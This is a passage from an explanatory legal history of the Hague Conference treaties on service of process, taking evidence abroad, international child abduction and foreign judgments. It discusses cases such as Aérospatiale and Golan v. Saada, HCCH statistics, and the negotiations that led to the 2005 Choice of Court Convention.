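Volkswagen warned that countries could now evade the treaty by defining service as always complete within their own borders. O'Connor thought it unlikely that a country would do this deliberately. Justice William Brennan and two colleagues agreed with the outcome but found it implausible that the drafters had left each country free to decide when the treaty would bind it. Their objection has some force, because the old *parquet* system had worked in much the same way. The ruling also treats foreign companies unequally, because a manufacturer with an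 American subsidiary may lose the treaty's protection while one that sells through an independent importer may keep it.

Officials call the Service Convention "non-mandatory but exclusive". National law decides whether a document must be sent abroad, but if it must, the sender has to use one of the treaty's channels. Officials at the 2024 meeting reaffirmed this and reported no difficulties in ten years. Because they operate the system, their report is little evidence of how it worked for defendants it never reached. They were also uneasy about contracts in which companies agree to be notified in some other way, because these could deprive defendants of the protections in Articles 15 and 16.

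The Supreme Court considered a different gap in *Water Splash v. Menon* (2017). Water Splash, a maker of aquatic playgrounds, sued a former employee who lived in Quebec. A Texas court allowed service by mail, she did not respond, and the company won by default. She then argued that the treaty did not allow service by mail. Article 10 protects the freedom to "send" judicial documents by post, while the treaty uses the word "service" elsewhere, so she read the article as covering only documents mailed for other purposes.

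The court unanimously disagreed and held that the article includes service. Service by mail is valid if the receiving country has not objected and the law of the court hearing the case allows it, so the result again depends on national law. Canada had not objected, so the justices sent the case back for the Texas courts to decide whether Texas law permitted the mailing.

### Evidence abroad and the American exception

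The 1970 Evidence Convention also relies on Central Authorities, for the harder task of taking evidence abroad. A court in one country sends a Letter of Request to another country's Central Authority, and a court there questions a witness or obtains a document. Using the model form is optional. The treaty also lets diplomats, consuls and specially appointed commissioners take evidence directly, though a party may exclude this route in whole or in part. By July 2024, seven parties had excluded it entirely and 18 partly, counting Hong Kong and Macao separately from mainland China.

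The main difficulty was American discovery. In US civil cases, each side can require the other to hand over broad categories of documents before trial, including documents the requesting side doesn't know exist. In most civil-law countries, the judge controls how evidence is gathered, and a party must usually identify the document it wants. Article 23 of the 1970 Evidence Convention therefore lets a state declare that it will not carry out requests for "pre-trial discovery of documents as known in Common Law countries".

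Of the 68 parties, 49 have used it. HCCH's *Table Reflecting the Applicability of Articles 15, 16, 17, 18 and 23* (2024) lists 28 full refusals, 21 qualified ones and 19 parties with no declaration, again counting Hong Kong and Macao separately. Common-law countries have used it too, including Australia with a full refusal and the United Kingdom with a qualified one.

Under the British declaration, a request cannot require someone to state which relevant documents they hold, or to produce any documents other than the particular ones it specifies. A litigant can still ask for the minutes of a named board meeting, but not for everything a company holds about its brakes. Bulgaria refuses all pre-trial requests for documents. In 2022 Germany replaced its blanket refusal with a qualified one, but it still rejects pre-trial requests aimed at people who are not parties to the lawsuit.

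The officials who met in 2024 said Article 23 was still causing misunderstanding. They said the British text expresses the article's purpose better than the article itself, and asked countries with blanket refusals to reconsider them.

A blanket refusal can also backfire because of the US Supreme Court's 1987 decision in *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. US District Court*. People injured when a French aircraft crashed in Iowa sued its makers, which the French state owned, and requested documents under the ordinary American rules. The companies replied that the documents were in France, where a statute made it a crime to hand them over, and that the claimants had to use the treaty.

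The court held that the Evidence Convention is optional, so an American judge who has authority over a foreign company can order it to produce documents directly, wherever they are. The majority doubted that the United States would have given up its own discovery rules for a treaty that let other members refuse document requests by declaration. Five of the nine justices also declined to make litigants try the treaty first. Trial judges must instead weigh the facts of each case, the interests of the countries involved and the chance that the treaty route would work.

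That last factor creates the problem for countries with blanket refusals. *The Special Commission on Documentary Evidence under the Evidence Convention* (2024), a post on the international judicial assistance blog Letters Blogatory, points out that an American judge is more likely to order ordinary discovery if the treaty route is closed. The foreign state then faces more intrusion than it would have under a narrower refusal. This argument applies only when the company holding the documents is a party to the American case. A US court usually can't order discovery from a non-party abroad, so a refusal can still keep that company's documents out of reach.

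Parties still disagree about whether the Evidence Convention is compulsory. The 2024 meeting encouraged every country to give priority to the treaty's procedures, whatever its legal view, and did not try to settle the disagreement.

### How much states use the three treaties

Since 2024 the HCCH has asked parties each year how many apostilles they issued and how many requests their Central Authorities received. The latest results (HCCH, 2026) cover 2025.

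| Treaty | What parties counted | 2024 | 2025 | Parties that answered for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apostille | Apostilles issued | 15,307,762 | 22,814,399 | 47% |
| Service | Requests received | 52,241 | 80,596 | 55% |
| Evidence | Letters of Request received | 4,678 | 6,210 | 60% or more |

Brazil issued the most apostilles in 2025, about 2.5 million, followed by Chile and the United States with more than 2 million each. The American figure leaves out 19 of the 56 state and territorial authorities. Germany received the most requests for service (17,321) and the most Letters of Request (1,641), although its data were incomplete.

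The 39 countries that reported for both years issued 12.1 million apostilles in 2024 and 13.1 million in 2025, a rise of about 8%. That figure is uncertain because some of their returns were partial. The total for all reporting countries rose by 49%, but the countries differed between the two years. Brazil, China, Morocco and Türkiye reported only for 2025, and India and Spain only for 2024.

The service figures have a similar flaw. Switzerland's count rose from 3,000 requests to 14,000, but the Swiss authorities extrapolated the second figure from cantons with 46% of the population. This change accounts for nearly two-fifths of the worldwide increase.

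The totals also omit much of what the treaties do. The service count covers only requests that went through a Central Authority, so it misses papers sent by post or through court officers abroad. France leaves those routes open, which may partly explain why it received only 712 requests in 2025, a small fraction of Germany's total. But France also received far fewer than the United Kingdom, which has not closed the postal route either. The figures do not show how long the requests took, how many failed or how often authorities refused them. Apostilles are counted when issued, whether or not the official abroad accepts the document.

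The evidence figures are the hardest to interpret. The United States received 498 Letters of Request in 2025, but no one counts the cases in which American judges did not use the treaty and ordered foreign companies to produce documents.

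## The Child Abduction Convention, 1980 to 2026

The 1980 Child Abduction Convention requires more of courts than the treaties on court papers do. A judge must send a child to another country, usually against the wishes of the parent who has the child and before any court has decided which parent the child should live with.

Custody law had given some parents a reason to abduct their children. Courts in most countries would hear a custody case about any child living there, and many felt free to ignore a foreign custody order. A parent who expected to lose at home could therefore move the child abroad, often to the country where that parent grew up, and ask a friendlier court for custody. Delay helped that parent, because judges hesitated to uproot a child who had settled. At an HCCH meeting in January 1976, a Canadian expert proposed a treaty on this "legal kidnapping".

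The HCCH's treaty sends an abducted child back to the country where the child was living, so that the courts there can decide custody. The drafters could instead have made countries enforce each other's custody orders, as a treaty adopted by the Council of Europe in 1980 does, but parents often take a child before there is an order to enforce. The Council of Europe's treaty has not spread beyond Europe.

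### One case, step by step

Suppose a Spanish man and an American woman live in Madrid with their six-year-old son. In July, with the father's agreement, the mother takes the boy to visit her family in Ohio. Their return tickets are for 31 August, but she stays, enrols him in a local school and asks an Ohio court for custody.

The trip was lawful, but keeping the boy in Ohio may not be. Article 3 of HCCH's *Convention on the Civil Aspects of International Child Abduction* (1980) makes it wrongful to take or keep a child in breach of custody rights that someone was actually exercising. Those rights depend on the law of the country where the child habitually lived just before being taken or kept. In Spain, married parents share authority over their children, and neither may decide alone to move a child abroad. The mother has therefore breached the father's rights, although no court has made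 an order about the boy.

Fairly weak rights can count as rights of custody under the Convention. In *Abbott v. Abbott* (2010), a father in Chile had only visiting rights and the power under Chilean law to veto his son's departure from the country. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this veto was a right of custody.

The Convention does not define habitual residence. In most cases nobody disputes it, but a baby's is harder to determine. In *Monasky v. Taglieri* (2020), a mother had taken her daughter from Italy to Ohio when the girl was about eight weeks old. The US Supreme Court held that a judge must look at all the circumstances, and that the parents need not have agreed on where to raise the child. It upheld an order returning the girl to Italy.

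The father in Madrid can apply to the Spanish Central Authority, which forwards his request to the American one, an office in the State Department. A Central Authority has more duties here than under the Service Convention. It must try to find the child, prevent further harm, seek a voluntary return and help start court proceedings if that fails. The father can also apply directly to a court in Ohio.

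Once the Ohio custody court learns of the wrongful retention, Article 16 bars it from deciding custody until a judge has ruled on the boy's return. That ruling is meant to come within six weeks of the start of the proceedings. If it doesn't, Article 11 entitles the father or a Central Authority to ask for the reasons, but the Convention sets no penalty for the delay.

If the father goes to court within a year of 1 September, the judge must order the boy's return "forthwith" unless an exception applies. If he goes later, the judge must still order it unless the boy has settled in his new surroundings.

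A return order sends the boy to Spain, but not necessarily to his father. His mother can travel with him and keep living with him there. Under Article 19, a return order does not settle custody. A Spanish judge does that, and may even let the mother move to Ohio with her son. Unlike the 1902 guardianship treaty, the 1980 treaty determines only which country's courts will hear the custody dispute, so countries with very different family laws can join without changing those laws.

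### When a court may refuse

The parent who opposes a return must prove that an exception applies. If the parent proves one, the judge "is not bound" to order the return under Article 13, but may still do so. A court can also dismiss the request because the child was not wrongfully taken.

*Global Report* (Lowe and Stephens, 2024), a survey commissioned by the HCCH, covers applications that Central Authorities received in 2021. Courts refused 283 of them, and the researchers learned the reasons for 240.

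| Reason for refusing return | Article | Share of the 240 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| The child did not habitually live in the country that asked | 3 | 19% |
| The applicant had no custody rights | 3 | 5% |
| More than a year had passed and the child had settled | 12 | 20% |
| The applicant was not exercising custody rights | 13(1)(a) | 5% |
| The applicant had consented beforehand | 13(1)(a) | 10% |
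| The applicant had accepted the move afterwards | 13(1)(a) | 4% |
| Grave risk of harm to the child, or of an intolerable situation | 13(1)(b) | 45% |
| A sufficiently mature child objected | 13(2) | 23% |
| Return would violate the refusing country's human rights principles | 20 | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because courts often cited several reasons. Article 20 is the Convention's closest equivalent to the public-policy exception in the choice-of-law treaties, but it is narrower, and only seven refusals relied on it. The Convention sets no age at which a child's objection counts. In 2021 the objecting children were just under ten on average, and in three cases they were four or five with no older sibling involved.

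### How the treaty reached 103 parties

France, Canada and Portugal provided the three ratifications the Convention needed, and it entered into force on 1 December 1983. States that were HCCH members in October 1980 can ratify it, and all others must accede. Under Article 38, as under the Evidence Convention, an accession takes effect only between the new party and the existing parties that declare they accept it. This caution is understandable, because a government that accepts a new party is promising to return children to the jurisdiction of that country's courts.

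The HCCH counted 101 parties in its *Status Table* (2019) and 103 at the end of 2025, after Botswana and Cabo Verde joined. The number appears not to have changed since. The Dutch government's *Recent depositary notifications* (2026), which list formal steps under the treaties it keeps, show several acceptances of earlier accessions up to 3 November but no new party. Bangladesh may join next. In January its government approved joining to help Bangladeshis living abroad, according to *Bangladesh to accede to Hague convention on child abduction* (2026), a report by the national news agency, BSS.

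The Convention has 103 parties, but it is not in force between every pair of them. It operates between the Netherlands and 95 of the other 102. Georgia acceded in 1997 but became a partner of the United States only in October 2024. Chile accepted seven earlier accessions in one batch in the autumn of 2026, and Iceland accepted six in March. Lowe and Stephens list three parties, Gabon, Guyana and Iraq, where the Convention does not operate at all. India has never joined, and China applies the treaty only in Hong Kong and Macao.

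### Japan joins in 2014

Japan belonged to the HCCH in 1980 but did not ratify the Convention until January 2014, and the treaty took effect there that April. Japanese law gave custody to only one parent after a divorce, and the other parent often lost contact with the child. The United States, France, Britain, Canada and others had pressed Japan for years over parents who took children there. Opponents in Japan answered that many of these parents were mothers escaping abuse and that the treaty would force them back.

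Japan's law implementing the Convention addressed that fear. Under it, judges assessing grave risk consider, among other factors, whether the parent seeking the return is likely to be violent towards the other parent in a way that would harm the child psychologically. The treaty's text does not mention violence between parents. Japan thus joined without changing the treaty or its own custody law, and it introduced joint custody after divorce only in April 2026.

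Because Japan ratified the Convention, it did not need other states to accept it, but it had to declare whether it accepted the states that had acceded earlier. It remains a small user of the treaty, with 23 incoming requests for a child's return in 2025, according to the HCCH.

### Who accepts newcomers for the EU

Only states can join the Child Abduction Convention, so the EU is not a party, although all its member states are. Brussels IIa, an EU regulation, added rules for abductions from one member state to another. In December 2011 the European Commission argued that this regulation gave the EU alone the power to decide whether to accept newcomers to the Convention. It proposed that all member states accept Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Gabon, Morocco, Russia, Seychelles and Singapore. Most governments thought the choice was still theirs, and the Council, where they vote on EU law, adopted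 none of the eight proposals.

The Commission took the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which agreed in *Opinion 1/13* (2014) that only the EU has the power to accept new countries' accession to the Convention. The Court was mainly concerned about abductions involving two member states and one outside country. If only one of the member states had accepted that country's accession, different rules would apply to the same child, and the regulation would no longer work uniformly.

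Only Italy agreed with the Commission that the EU's power was exclusive, according to *A Critical Analysis of the Judicial Activism of the Court of Justice* by Beaumont, a law professor at Aberdeen. Sixteen governments argued that the power was not exclusive, and France, Greece and Poland argued that the EU had no such power at all. Beaumont objects that the judges gave no evidence that separate acceptances would affect the regulation, which does not cover abductions between a member state and an outside country. The Commission also weakened its own case by letting member states deposit more than 300 acceptances before it acted, even though it argued that the EU's power had been exclusive since August 2004.

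Before 2014, an EU member state could accept a new country's accession on its own. Since the ruling, the Council must authorise the member states to accept each accession, after a vote in the European Parliament, and each state then deposits its own declaration. Cabo Verde acceded in October 2022. Parliament approved its acceptance on 17 June 2026 by 659 votes to 1, according to the European Parliament's *Hague Convention (1980) on the Civil Aspects of International Child Abduction* (2026). Notices of acceptance by Greece and the Netherlands followed in August, and by Luxembourg and Lithuania in October. Given that vote, opposition to Cabo Verde is unlikely to have caused the delay.

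### What happened to the applications of 2021

The best evidence on how the Convention works comes from five surveys led by Nigel Lowe of Cardiff University, covering applications from 1999, 2003, 2008, 2015 and 2021. For the 2021 applications, Lowe and Stephens sent a questionnaire to every Central Authority and received answers from 77 of the 101 states then party to the Convention. They estimate that these answers cover 95% of all applications made through Central Authorities that year. They followed each case until 30 June 2023, which gave every application at least eighteen months to finish. The survey leaves out parents who went directly to a court.

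| | 1999 | 2003 | 2008 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that answered | 39 | 58 | 60 | 76 | 77 |
| Applications that ended in the child's return | 50% | 51% | 46% | 45% | 39% |
| Court decisions that ordered return | 74% | 66% | 61% | 65% | 59% |
| Average days to a return order | 107 | 125 | 166 | 158 | 197 |
| Average days to a refusal | 147 | 233 | 286 | 245 | 268 |

The return rate is a poor measure of compliance. In 2021, 39% of applications ended in the child's return, 16% voluntarily and 23% by court order. Courts refused another 13%, and a refusal under Article 13 can be a correct use of the treaty. Applicants withdrew 10%, often for reasons the Central Authorities did not record. In 6%, the parents agreed that the child should stay. Central Authorities closed 8% because the applicant did nothing further.

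The delays are clearer evidence of trouble. Central Authorities took 80 days on average to send an application to court, and the courts then took 152 days to reach a final decision, including any appeal, compared with the Convention's six-week benchmark. Among cases that ended in a return order, the share decided within 90 days of the Central Authority receiving the application fell from 59% in 1999 to 22% in 2021.

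Even these averages flatter the system, because they include only finished cases. In June 2023, 233 applications, or 11%, were still open.

Appeals account for part of the delay. Parents appealed in 42% of the cases that went to court in 2021, compared with 24% in 2008. Where both results were known, the appeal produced the same outcome as the first decision 81% of the time. Cases decided on appeal took 278 days on average.

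The pandemic may have made 2021 unusual, since courts closed and families could not travel. Central Authorities received 18% fewer return applications in 2020 than in 2019, and the number had not fully recovered by 2022. But the return rate had been falling and the time to a return order mostly rising since 2003, so the pandemic cannot be the whole explanation. The five surveys also covered a widening range of countries, and the early figures may look better partly because they came from fewer, more experienced ones.

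### The count for 2025

The HCCH's yearly count also covers this treaty. For 2025, Central Authorities reported 3,276 incoming applications for a child's return and 608 for access, meaning contact with a child who lives abroad. For 2024, they reported 2,481 and 454. As with requests for service, the count does not measure outcomes or delays.

Most of the increase comes from a change in which states reported. Colombia reported for the first time and added 330 return applications, more than any country except the United States. The 47 states that reported in both years received 2,273 applications in 2024 and 2,644 in 2025, a rise of 16%.

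The United States accounts for 259 of those 371 extra applications, and its number is doubtful. It told the HCCH that it received 812 return and access applications in 2025. The U.S. Department of State's *Incoming Hague Convention Cases to the U.S. Central Authority* lists 390 new cases for that year, or 950 including cases left over from earlier years. The two counts may use different definitions of an application, but neither State Department figure matches 812. The other 46 states together received about 6% more return applications than in 2024.

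### Mothers who report violence

The drafters had mainly pictured a father who had lost custody, or feared he would, and ran off with the child. But in every survey, most of the people who took children were mothers, with 69% in 1999 and 75% in 2021. Almost all of those mothers (94%) were the child's main carer or shared that role.

Critics argue that many of these women are escaping a violent partner. A return order leaves the mother to choose between going back to the country where he lives and letting the child go without her. Article 13(1)(b) does not cover her safety directly, because it concerns only harm to the child. A judge who believes that the father beat the mother must still decide whether returning would put the child at grave risk.

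Nobody knows how many cases involve violence. Lowe and Stephens did not ask about it, and they recorded a ground only where it led to a refusal, so their figures don't show how many mothers raised violence and lost. Courts cited grave risk in 45% of refusals in 2021, up from 25% in 2015. Yet they refused applications against mothers about as often as those against fathers (14% and 13%). The critics' claim that courts return children despite violence therefore rests mostly on individual judgments and interviews with mothers.

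Defenders of a strict reading worry that a wider exception would turn the hearing into the custody trial that the treaty reserves for the home country. To find out what happened in a marriage, a judge in Ohio would need police records from Madrid and testimony from doctors and neighbours there, and the parent who took the child would gain from every month of delay. Some parents who abduct children are themselves violent. These are good reasons to keep the hearing short, but they assume that the home country's courts will protect the mother and child once they return.

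In 2020 the HCCH published a guide to Article 13(1)(b) that is meant to serve both concerns. Under the guide, a judge should first ask whether the allegations are detailed and serious enough to amount to a grave risk if true. If they are, the judge should weigh the evidence, along with any measures that could protect the child in the home country, such as an order keeping the father away. Courts do not have to follow the guide.

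The U.S. Supreme Court considered protective measures in *Golan v. Saada* (2022). Narkis Golan, an American, married Isacco Saada, an Italian, and they lived in Milan. He was violent towards her throughout the relationship. In 2018 she took their two-year-old son to a wedding in the United States, moved into a domestic violence shelter and did not go back. Saada asked a federal court in New York to order the boy's return.

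The trial judge found that returning the boy would expose him to a grave risk of harm. She ordered his return anyway, because precedent in that part of the country required her to look for any measure that might make it safe. She first relied on Saada's promises, which included paying Golan $30,000 and staying away from her. An appeals court rejected that plan because the promises might not be enforceable in Italy. Nine months later, after an Italian court had issued a protective order, the judge ordered the boy's return again.

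The Supreme Court unanimously held that the Convention does not require a judge who finds a grave risk to examine every possible protective measure. A judge may consider them, but must put the child's safety first, avoid deciding custody and act quickly. The justices sent the case back, and in August 2022, almost four years into the dispute, the trial judge ordered the boy's return for a third time. The ruling gave American judges more freedom to refuse a return, but did not make refusal more likely in any particular case.

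The same article works differently inside the EU. Under Brussels IIa, a court could not refuse to return a child because of grave risk once someone had shown that adequate arrangements would protect the child afterwards. The regulation that replaced it in 2022 has a similar rule. Enforceable protection is also easier to arrange within the EU because all member states belong to the 1996 Child Protection Convention, which makes certain urgent protective orders from one party valid in the others. That convention had 58 parties at the end of 2025, but the United States has only signed it, not ratified it.

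According to *Two New European Parliament Studies on the 1980 Hague Convention* (2026), a post by the European Association of Private International Law (EAPIL), the scholar Marilyn Freeman has compared how Australia, Brazil, Japan and Switzerland handle such cases. She suggests that some carefully limited variation may help an old treaty stay useful. But if countries differ too much, a parent planning to leave has a reason to choose the one whose courts most readily refuse to return children, which is the behaviour the treaty was meant to end. The HCCH has held two international forums on domestic violence and Article 13(1)(b), the second in Fortaleza, Brazil, in October 2025, but the treaty's wording has not changed since 1980.

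### Did wide membership bring compliance?

Countries process applications under the same treaty at very different speeds. In the 2021 survey, applications sent to Norway took 53 days on average, compared with 90 for Austria, 363 for Brazil and 384 for Türkiye. Ecuador still had 25 of its 29 cases open at the cut-off. Most of these averages rest on fewer than 25 cases, so a few long lawsuits could distort them, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

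Although the United States has applied the Convention since 1988, its Central Authority took an average of 156 days to get an application to court, compared with four days for Austria's.

The U.S. Department of State's *Annual Report to Congress on International Child Abduction* is the best-known attempt to name governments that do not comply. In 2025 the department handled 908 abduction cases, 845 of them from parents who wanted a child returned to the United States. That year 256 children came back, 181 from countries where the Convention applies and 75 from countries with no agreement. These totals don't show that the treaty made return more likely, because the report doesn't compare them with the number of children taken to each group of countries.

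American law defines a "pattern of noncompliance" as a persistent failure to carry out the Convention. Signs include a Central Authority that regularly fails in its duties, courts that regularly misapply the treaty, police who do not enforce return orders, and 30% or more of a country's cases staying unresolved for over a year. Countries outside the Convention can also be cited, as India and Jordan have been. Brazil and South Korea are among the parties cited in recent years.

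Argentina heads the list published in 2026, as it has every list since 2015. According to the report, 57% of its cases remained unresolved for more than a year, but that is only four of seven cases. Still, twelve consecutive citations are hard to attribute to chance. The Argentine Central Authority cooperates well, and officials there found missing children in 13 days on average. The delays are in the appeal courts. The department blames slow procedure, and bills to speed it up have stalled in Argentina for more than ten years.

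The Convention requires judges to act quickly but leaves each country's court procedure unchanged. This made it easy to join, because governments did not have to rewrite their rules on hearings and appeals, but it also means that slow court systems stay slow after joining. EU states responded by setting their own deadlines. Since August 2022, their courts have had six weeks to decide at first instance and another six on appeal, barring exceptional circumstances, while courts in Buenos Aires have no such binding limit.

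The other parties have few ways to respond. Article 38 lets a government study a new party before accepting it, but the Convention has no procedure for withdrawing that acceptance later. A dissatisfied party can complain, or it can leave the treaty, which ends its treaty relations with every other party. Congress has authorized the State Department to take measures ranging from formal protests to cuts in foreign aid, but none has ended the delays in Argentina.

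Japan is the more hopeful case. The State Department cited it in 2018 because court officers could not carry out return orders against parents who resisted. Under Japanese law at the time, officers could collect a child only if the parent who had taken the child was present, so that parent could block an order by staying away. Japan's parliament dropped that condition in 2019, and the department took Japan off its list the same year. Foreign pressure probably helped, but the change to enforcement law was small, and Japan's government wanted to make it.

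## Failed and narrow treaties on courts and judgments, 1965 to 2005

Enforcing a foreign commercial judgment requires more of a court than returning an abducted child, because the court must help collect a debt that a foreign judge imposed. The HCCH tried for forty years to write a general treaty on such judgments and on which country's courts may hear a case. Two early treaties had no practical effect, a third attempt failed in 2001, and the treaty concluded in 2005 covers only disputes in which the parties had already agreed on a court.

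### Two treaties without effect

According to the *Final Act* (1965) of the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), delegates from 23 states met in The Hague in October 1964. They drafted the Service Convention and a treaty that would have made courts respect contract clauses naming the court for future disputes. HCCH's *Convention of 25 November 1965 on the Choice of Court* lists no parties to the second treaty, which only Israel signed and never ratified. According to Basedow, a 1958 treaty on the same kind of clause also did not get the ratifications it needed.

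The 1971 treaty on foreign judgments was more ambitious. It required a court to accept a judgment if the foreign court had heard the case on one of several listed grounds, such as the defendant living in that country or having a branch there that made the disputed deal. The enforcing court could not re-examine the merits and could refuse only for a few reasons, such as fraud or a conflict with public policy.

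But under Article 21 of the 1971 treaty, two parties had no duty to enforce each other's judgments until they had also concluded a separate "Supplementary Agreement". Article 23 lists 23 points that the two governments could settle in that agreement, from the meaning of "civil and commercial matters" to the rate of interest on a judgment. Cyprus, the Netherlands and Portugal ratified the treaty, which entered into force in August 1979, and Albania and Kuwait joined later. No two of the five have concluded a Supplementary Agreement, so the treaty has never obliged any court to enforce a foreign judgment.

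The extra step let a government join the treaty and still choose whose courts to trust. Basedow points out that judges in some countries take bribes or lack independence, and that diplomats are too polite to say so in negotiations. The Child Abduction Convention later let governments make a similar choice by simple declaration, but the 1971 treaty required each pair of governments to negotiate a separate agreement. Linking all 26 states to which the treaty was first open would have taken 325 agreements.

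### The European alternative

Meanwhile, some European states dealt with judgments through the European Economic Community. Late in the talks on its 1957 founding treaty, the delegations realised that firms would trade more readily if they could collect debts across borders, so they added an article telling the members to negotiate on judgments. This led to the Brussels Convention of September 1968, which took effect in 1973 among the six original members. It settled which of their courts could hear a case and required each country to enforce the others' judgments. In 1988 the Lugano Convention extended nearly the same rules to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), a group of countries outside the Community.

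The Brussels Convention probably caused the 1971 Hague treaty to fail, according to *Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (von Mehren, 1994). Von Mehren, a Harvard professor who negotiated for the United States, thought the European Community's six original members naturally preferred a treaty that also served European integration. States that joined the Community later had little choice but to accept the Brussels Convention.

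The Brussels system is only part of the explanation. The Netherlands belonged to it and ratified the Hague treaty anyway. Portugal did not sign the Brussels Convention until 1989, so for a decade the two countries could have used the Hague treaty between them, but they never concluded the Supplementary Agreement it required. Japan, Israel and the United States were outside the Brussels system and did not join the Hague treaty either. The need for a Supplementary Agreement probably discouraged governments that had no European alternative.

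The Brussels Convention also made things worse for outsiders. French law, for example, lets a French citizen sue almost anyone in France, even over events that have nothing to do with the country. Lawyers call this kind of jurisdiction exorbitant. The Brussels Convention barred this rule against a defendant living in another member state, but not against one living in the United States. If the American defendant lost, German and Italian courts had to enforce the French judgment against any property the defendant had in their countries. Von Mehren called the practice "lamentable". The HCCH had adopted a protocol to the 1971 treaty that would have required parties to refuse such judgments, but the protocol failed along with the treaty.

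### The American proposal of 1992

The United States had long avoided treaties on judgments. Its courts usually enforced foreign judgments anyway, under state law, but American judgments were often hard to enforce abroad. Some foreign courts demanded proof of reciprocity, and some re-examined the whole case.

The American government first tried to negotiate a treaty with the United Kingdom, and the negotiators initialled a text in 1976. British manufacturers and insurers feared the size of American damages awards, especially for faulty products. The text therefore excluded punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond the loss it caused, and a later revision let British courts reduce any award far above what they would have granted. The talks still broke down in 1980. Von Mehren, one of the two main American negotiators, thought British industry preferred the risks it already knew to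 those of a treaty.

In 1991 he sounded out Dutch and British officials about a treaty between the United States and the countries of the Community and EFTA. The United States could not join the Lugano Convention, because American courts would have had to enforce judgments based on exorbitant claims of jurisdiction that the US Constitution does not allow. A new treaty with the Europeans alone seemed possible, but the United States would have been negotiating with a bloc that had already settled its position. In the HCCH, other countries would be negotiating alongside it. On 5 May 1992 the State Department's legal adviser wrote to the HCCH to propose a worldwide treaty.

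Experts from nine countries, including China, Egypt and Venezuela, met that October. They agreed unanimously that the HCCH should attempt a treaty, which they cautiously judged "technically feasible". The main choice was among three types of treaty, which von Mehren compares.

| Type of treaty | Where a claimant may sue | Judgments that other parties must enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | National law decides | Those based on a ground listed in the treaty | The 1971 Hague treaty |
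| Double | Only on the grounds listed in the treaty | All judgments the treaty covers | The Brussels and Lugano Conventions |
| Mixed | On approved grounds, and on others that national law allows, but never on banned grounds | Those based on an approved ground | The American proposal |

Lawyers call the approved grounds in a mixed treaty the white list and the banned ones the black list. Grounds on neither list fall in a grey zone, where a court may hear the case but other countries need not enforce the result.

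A double treaty is the clearest for litigants, who can read in one text where they may sue and where the judgment will be recognised. The United States opposed it because a closed list of grounds for jurisdiction would stop courts from adapting to new kinds of business. Von Mehren also expected bargaining to lengthen the list, as each delegation accepted the others' preferred grounds in return for its own. He conceded that in the grey zone of a mixed treaty the law would be as unclear as with no treaty.

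### The 1999 draft and the collapse of 2001

The talks became known as the Judgments Project. In October 1999 a committee of government experts adopted a preliminary draft. It took the mixed form the Americans had wanted, but they disliked much of the content of its lists. The committee had decided many points by majority vote, and the European states, most of which already shared the Brussels rules, outnumbered the United States. By 2000 von Mehren was writing that the talks had reached an impasse.

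The sharpest dispute was over "doing business" jurisdiction. At the time, courts in many American states heard any claim against a company that regularly did business there, including claims about events elsewhere. If the Rotterdam seller of the packaging machine had a busy sales office in New York, the São Paulo producer might have been able to sue it there, even though the machine had no connection to New York. The 1999 draft put this kind of jurisdiction on the black list unless the dispute arose from the company's business in that place. Europeans considered the practice exorbitant, while American trial lawyers did not want to lose it. The US Supreme Court abolished most of it on constitutional grounds in *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), thirteen years after the change could have helped the negotiators.

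The internet was barely used for commerce when the United States made its proposal. The draft let a victim sue where an injury occurred unless the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen harm there. Under this rule, a factory that discharges waste into a river could be sued in a few places, but a publisher whose website anyone can read might be sued in dozens of countries, some with much stricter defamation laws. Courts elsewhere would then have to enforce the judgments.

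Online sales also made consumer protection harder to settle. Much like European law, the draft generally let consumers sue at home if the seller had directed its business there, even if the original contract required them to sue elsewhere. But American courts often upheld such clauses, and online sellers feared lawsuits in every country they shipped to.

The delegates largely accepted that only the courts of the country that had registered a patent should decide whether it was valid. They could not agree on whether only those courts should also decide infringement cases, which concern the unauthorised use of a patent. Many infringement cases depend on validity, because the usual defence is that the patent should never have been granted.

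These disputes reflected a difference over how judges should treat two lawsuits about the same matter. In the civil-law tradition, the court that receives a case first keeps it and all others must stop, which rewards whoever files first. Common-law courts usually let both cases run, but a judge may stop one if another country's court is clearly more suitable. This approach costs more, and its outcome is hard to predict. Basedow adds that Britain regards its courts as a source of export earnings and has little reason to turn foreign litigants away.

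Diplomats meeting in June 2001 worked by consensus and put square brackets around wording they could not agree on. *The Case for a U.S. Declaration Under Article 22* (Brand, 2026) reprints their article on parallel lawsuits. Under its main rule, the second court had to wait for the first unless the first was too slow. The first court could also give way if it found the second clearly more appropriate.

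A further exception covered a claimant who sued only to establish that it owed nothing. Suppose the Rotterdam seller, expecting trouble, quickly asked a Dutch court for such a ruling, and the producer then sued for its money in São Paulo. The Dutch court would have had to stop if the producer asked it to and the Brazilian judgment was likely to qualify for enforcement. The compromise required this much detail, and the article dealt with only one of the disputed subjects. The governments never held the planned second half of the conference.

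The problem of parallel lawsuits is still unresolved. A public consultation on a draft treaty devoted to it closed in January 2026 (HCCH, 2026).

### What survived in 2005

After 2001 the negotiators settled on the consent of both sides as a ground of jurisdiction that every delegation could accept. If two companies have agreed in their contract to litigate in one place, a judge need not ask whether doing business or running a website there is enough to give the court jurisdiction. Brand, who took part in the negotiations, also saw a treaty based on consent as a counterpart to the 1958 New York Convention, under which more than 170 countries honour agreements to arbitrate and enforce the resulting awards. Without a similar treaty for courts, a firm that wanted a result it could enforce abroad had a strong reason to choose arbitrators over judges.

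The HCCH concluded the Choice of Court Convention on 30 June 2005. It applies to exclusive agreements, under which only one country's courts may hear the parties' disputes. A clause that names one country's courts counts as exclusive unless the parties expressly say otherwise.

Suppose the buyer of the packaging machine is in Mexico City instead of São Paulo, and the contract sends all disputes to the courts of Singapore. The treaty binds Singapore, Mexico and, through the EU, the Netherlands. Its three main rules work as follows:

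- Under Article 5, the Singapore court must hear the case and cannot decline because another country seems more suitable.
- Under Article 6, courts in Mexico and the Netherlands must turn the case away. There are a few exceptions, for example if upholding the clause would be manifestly unjust.
- Under Article 8, the other parties must recognise and enforce Singapore's judgment without reviewing the merits. Article 9 allows refusal on limited grounds, such as fraud or a failure to notify the defendant in time.

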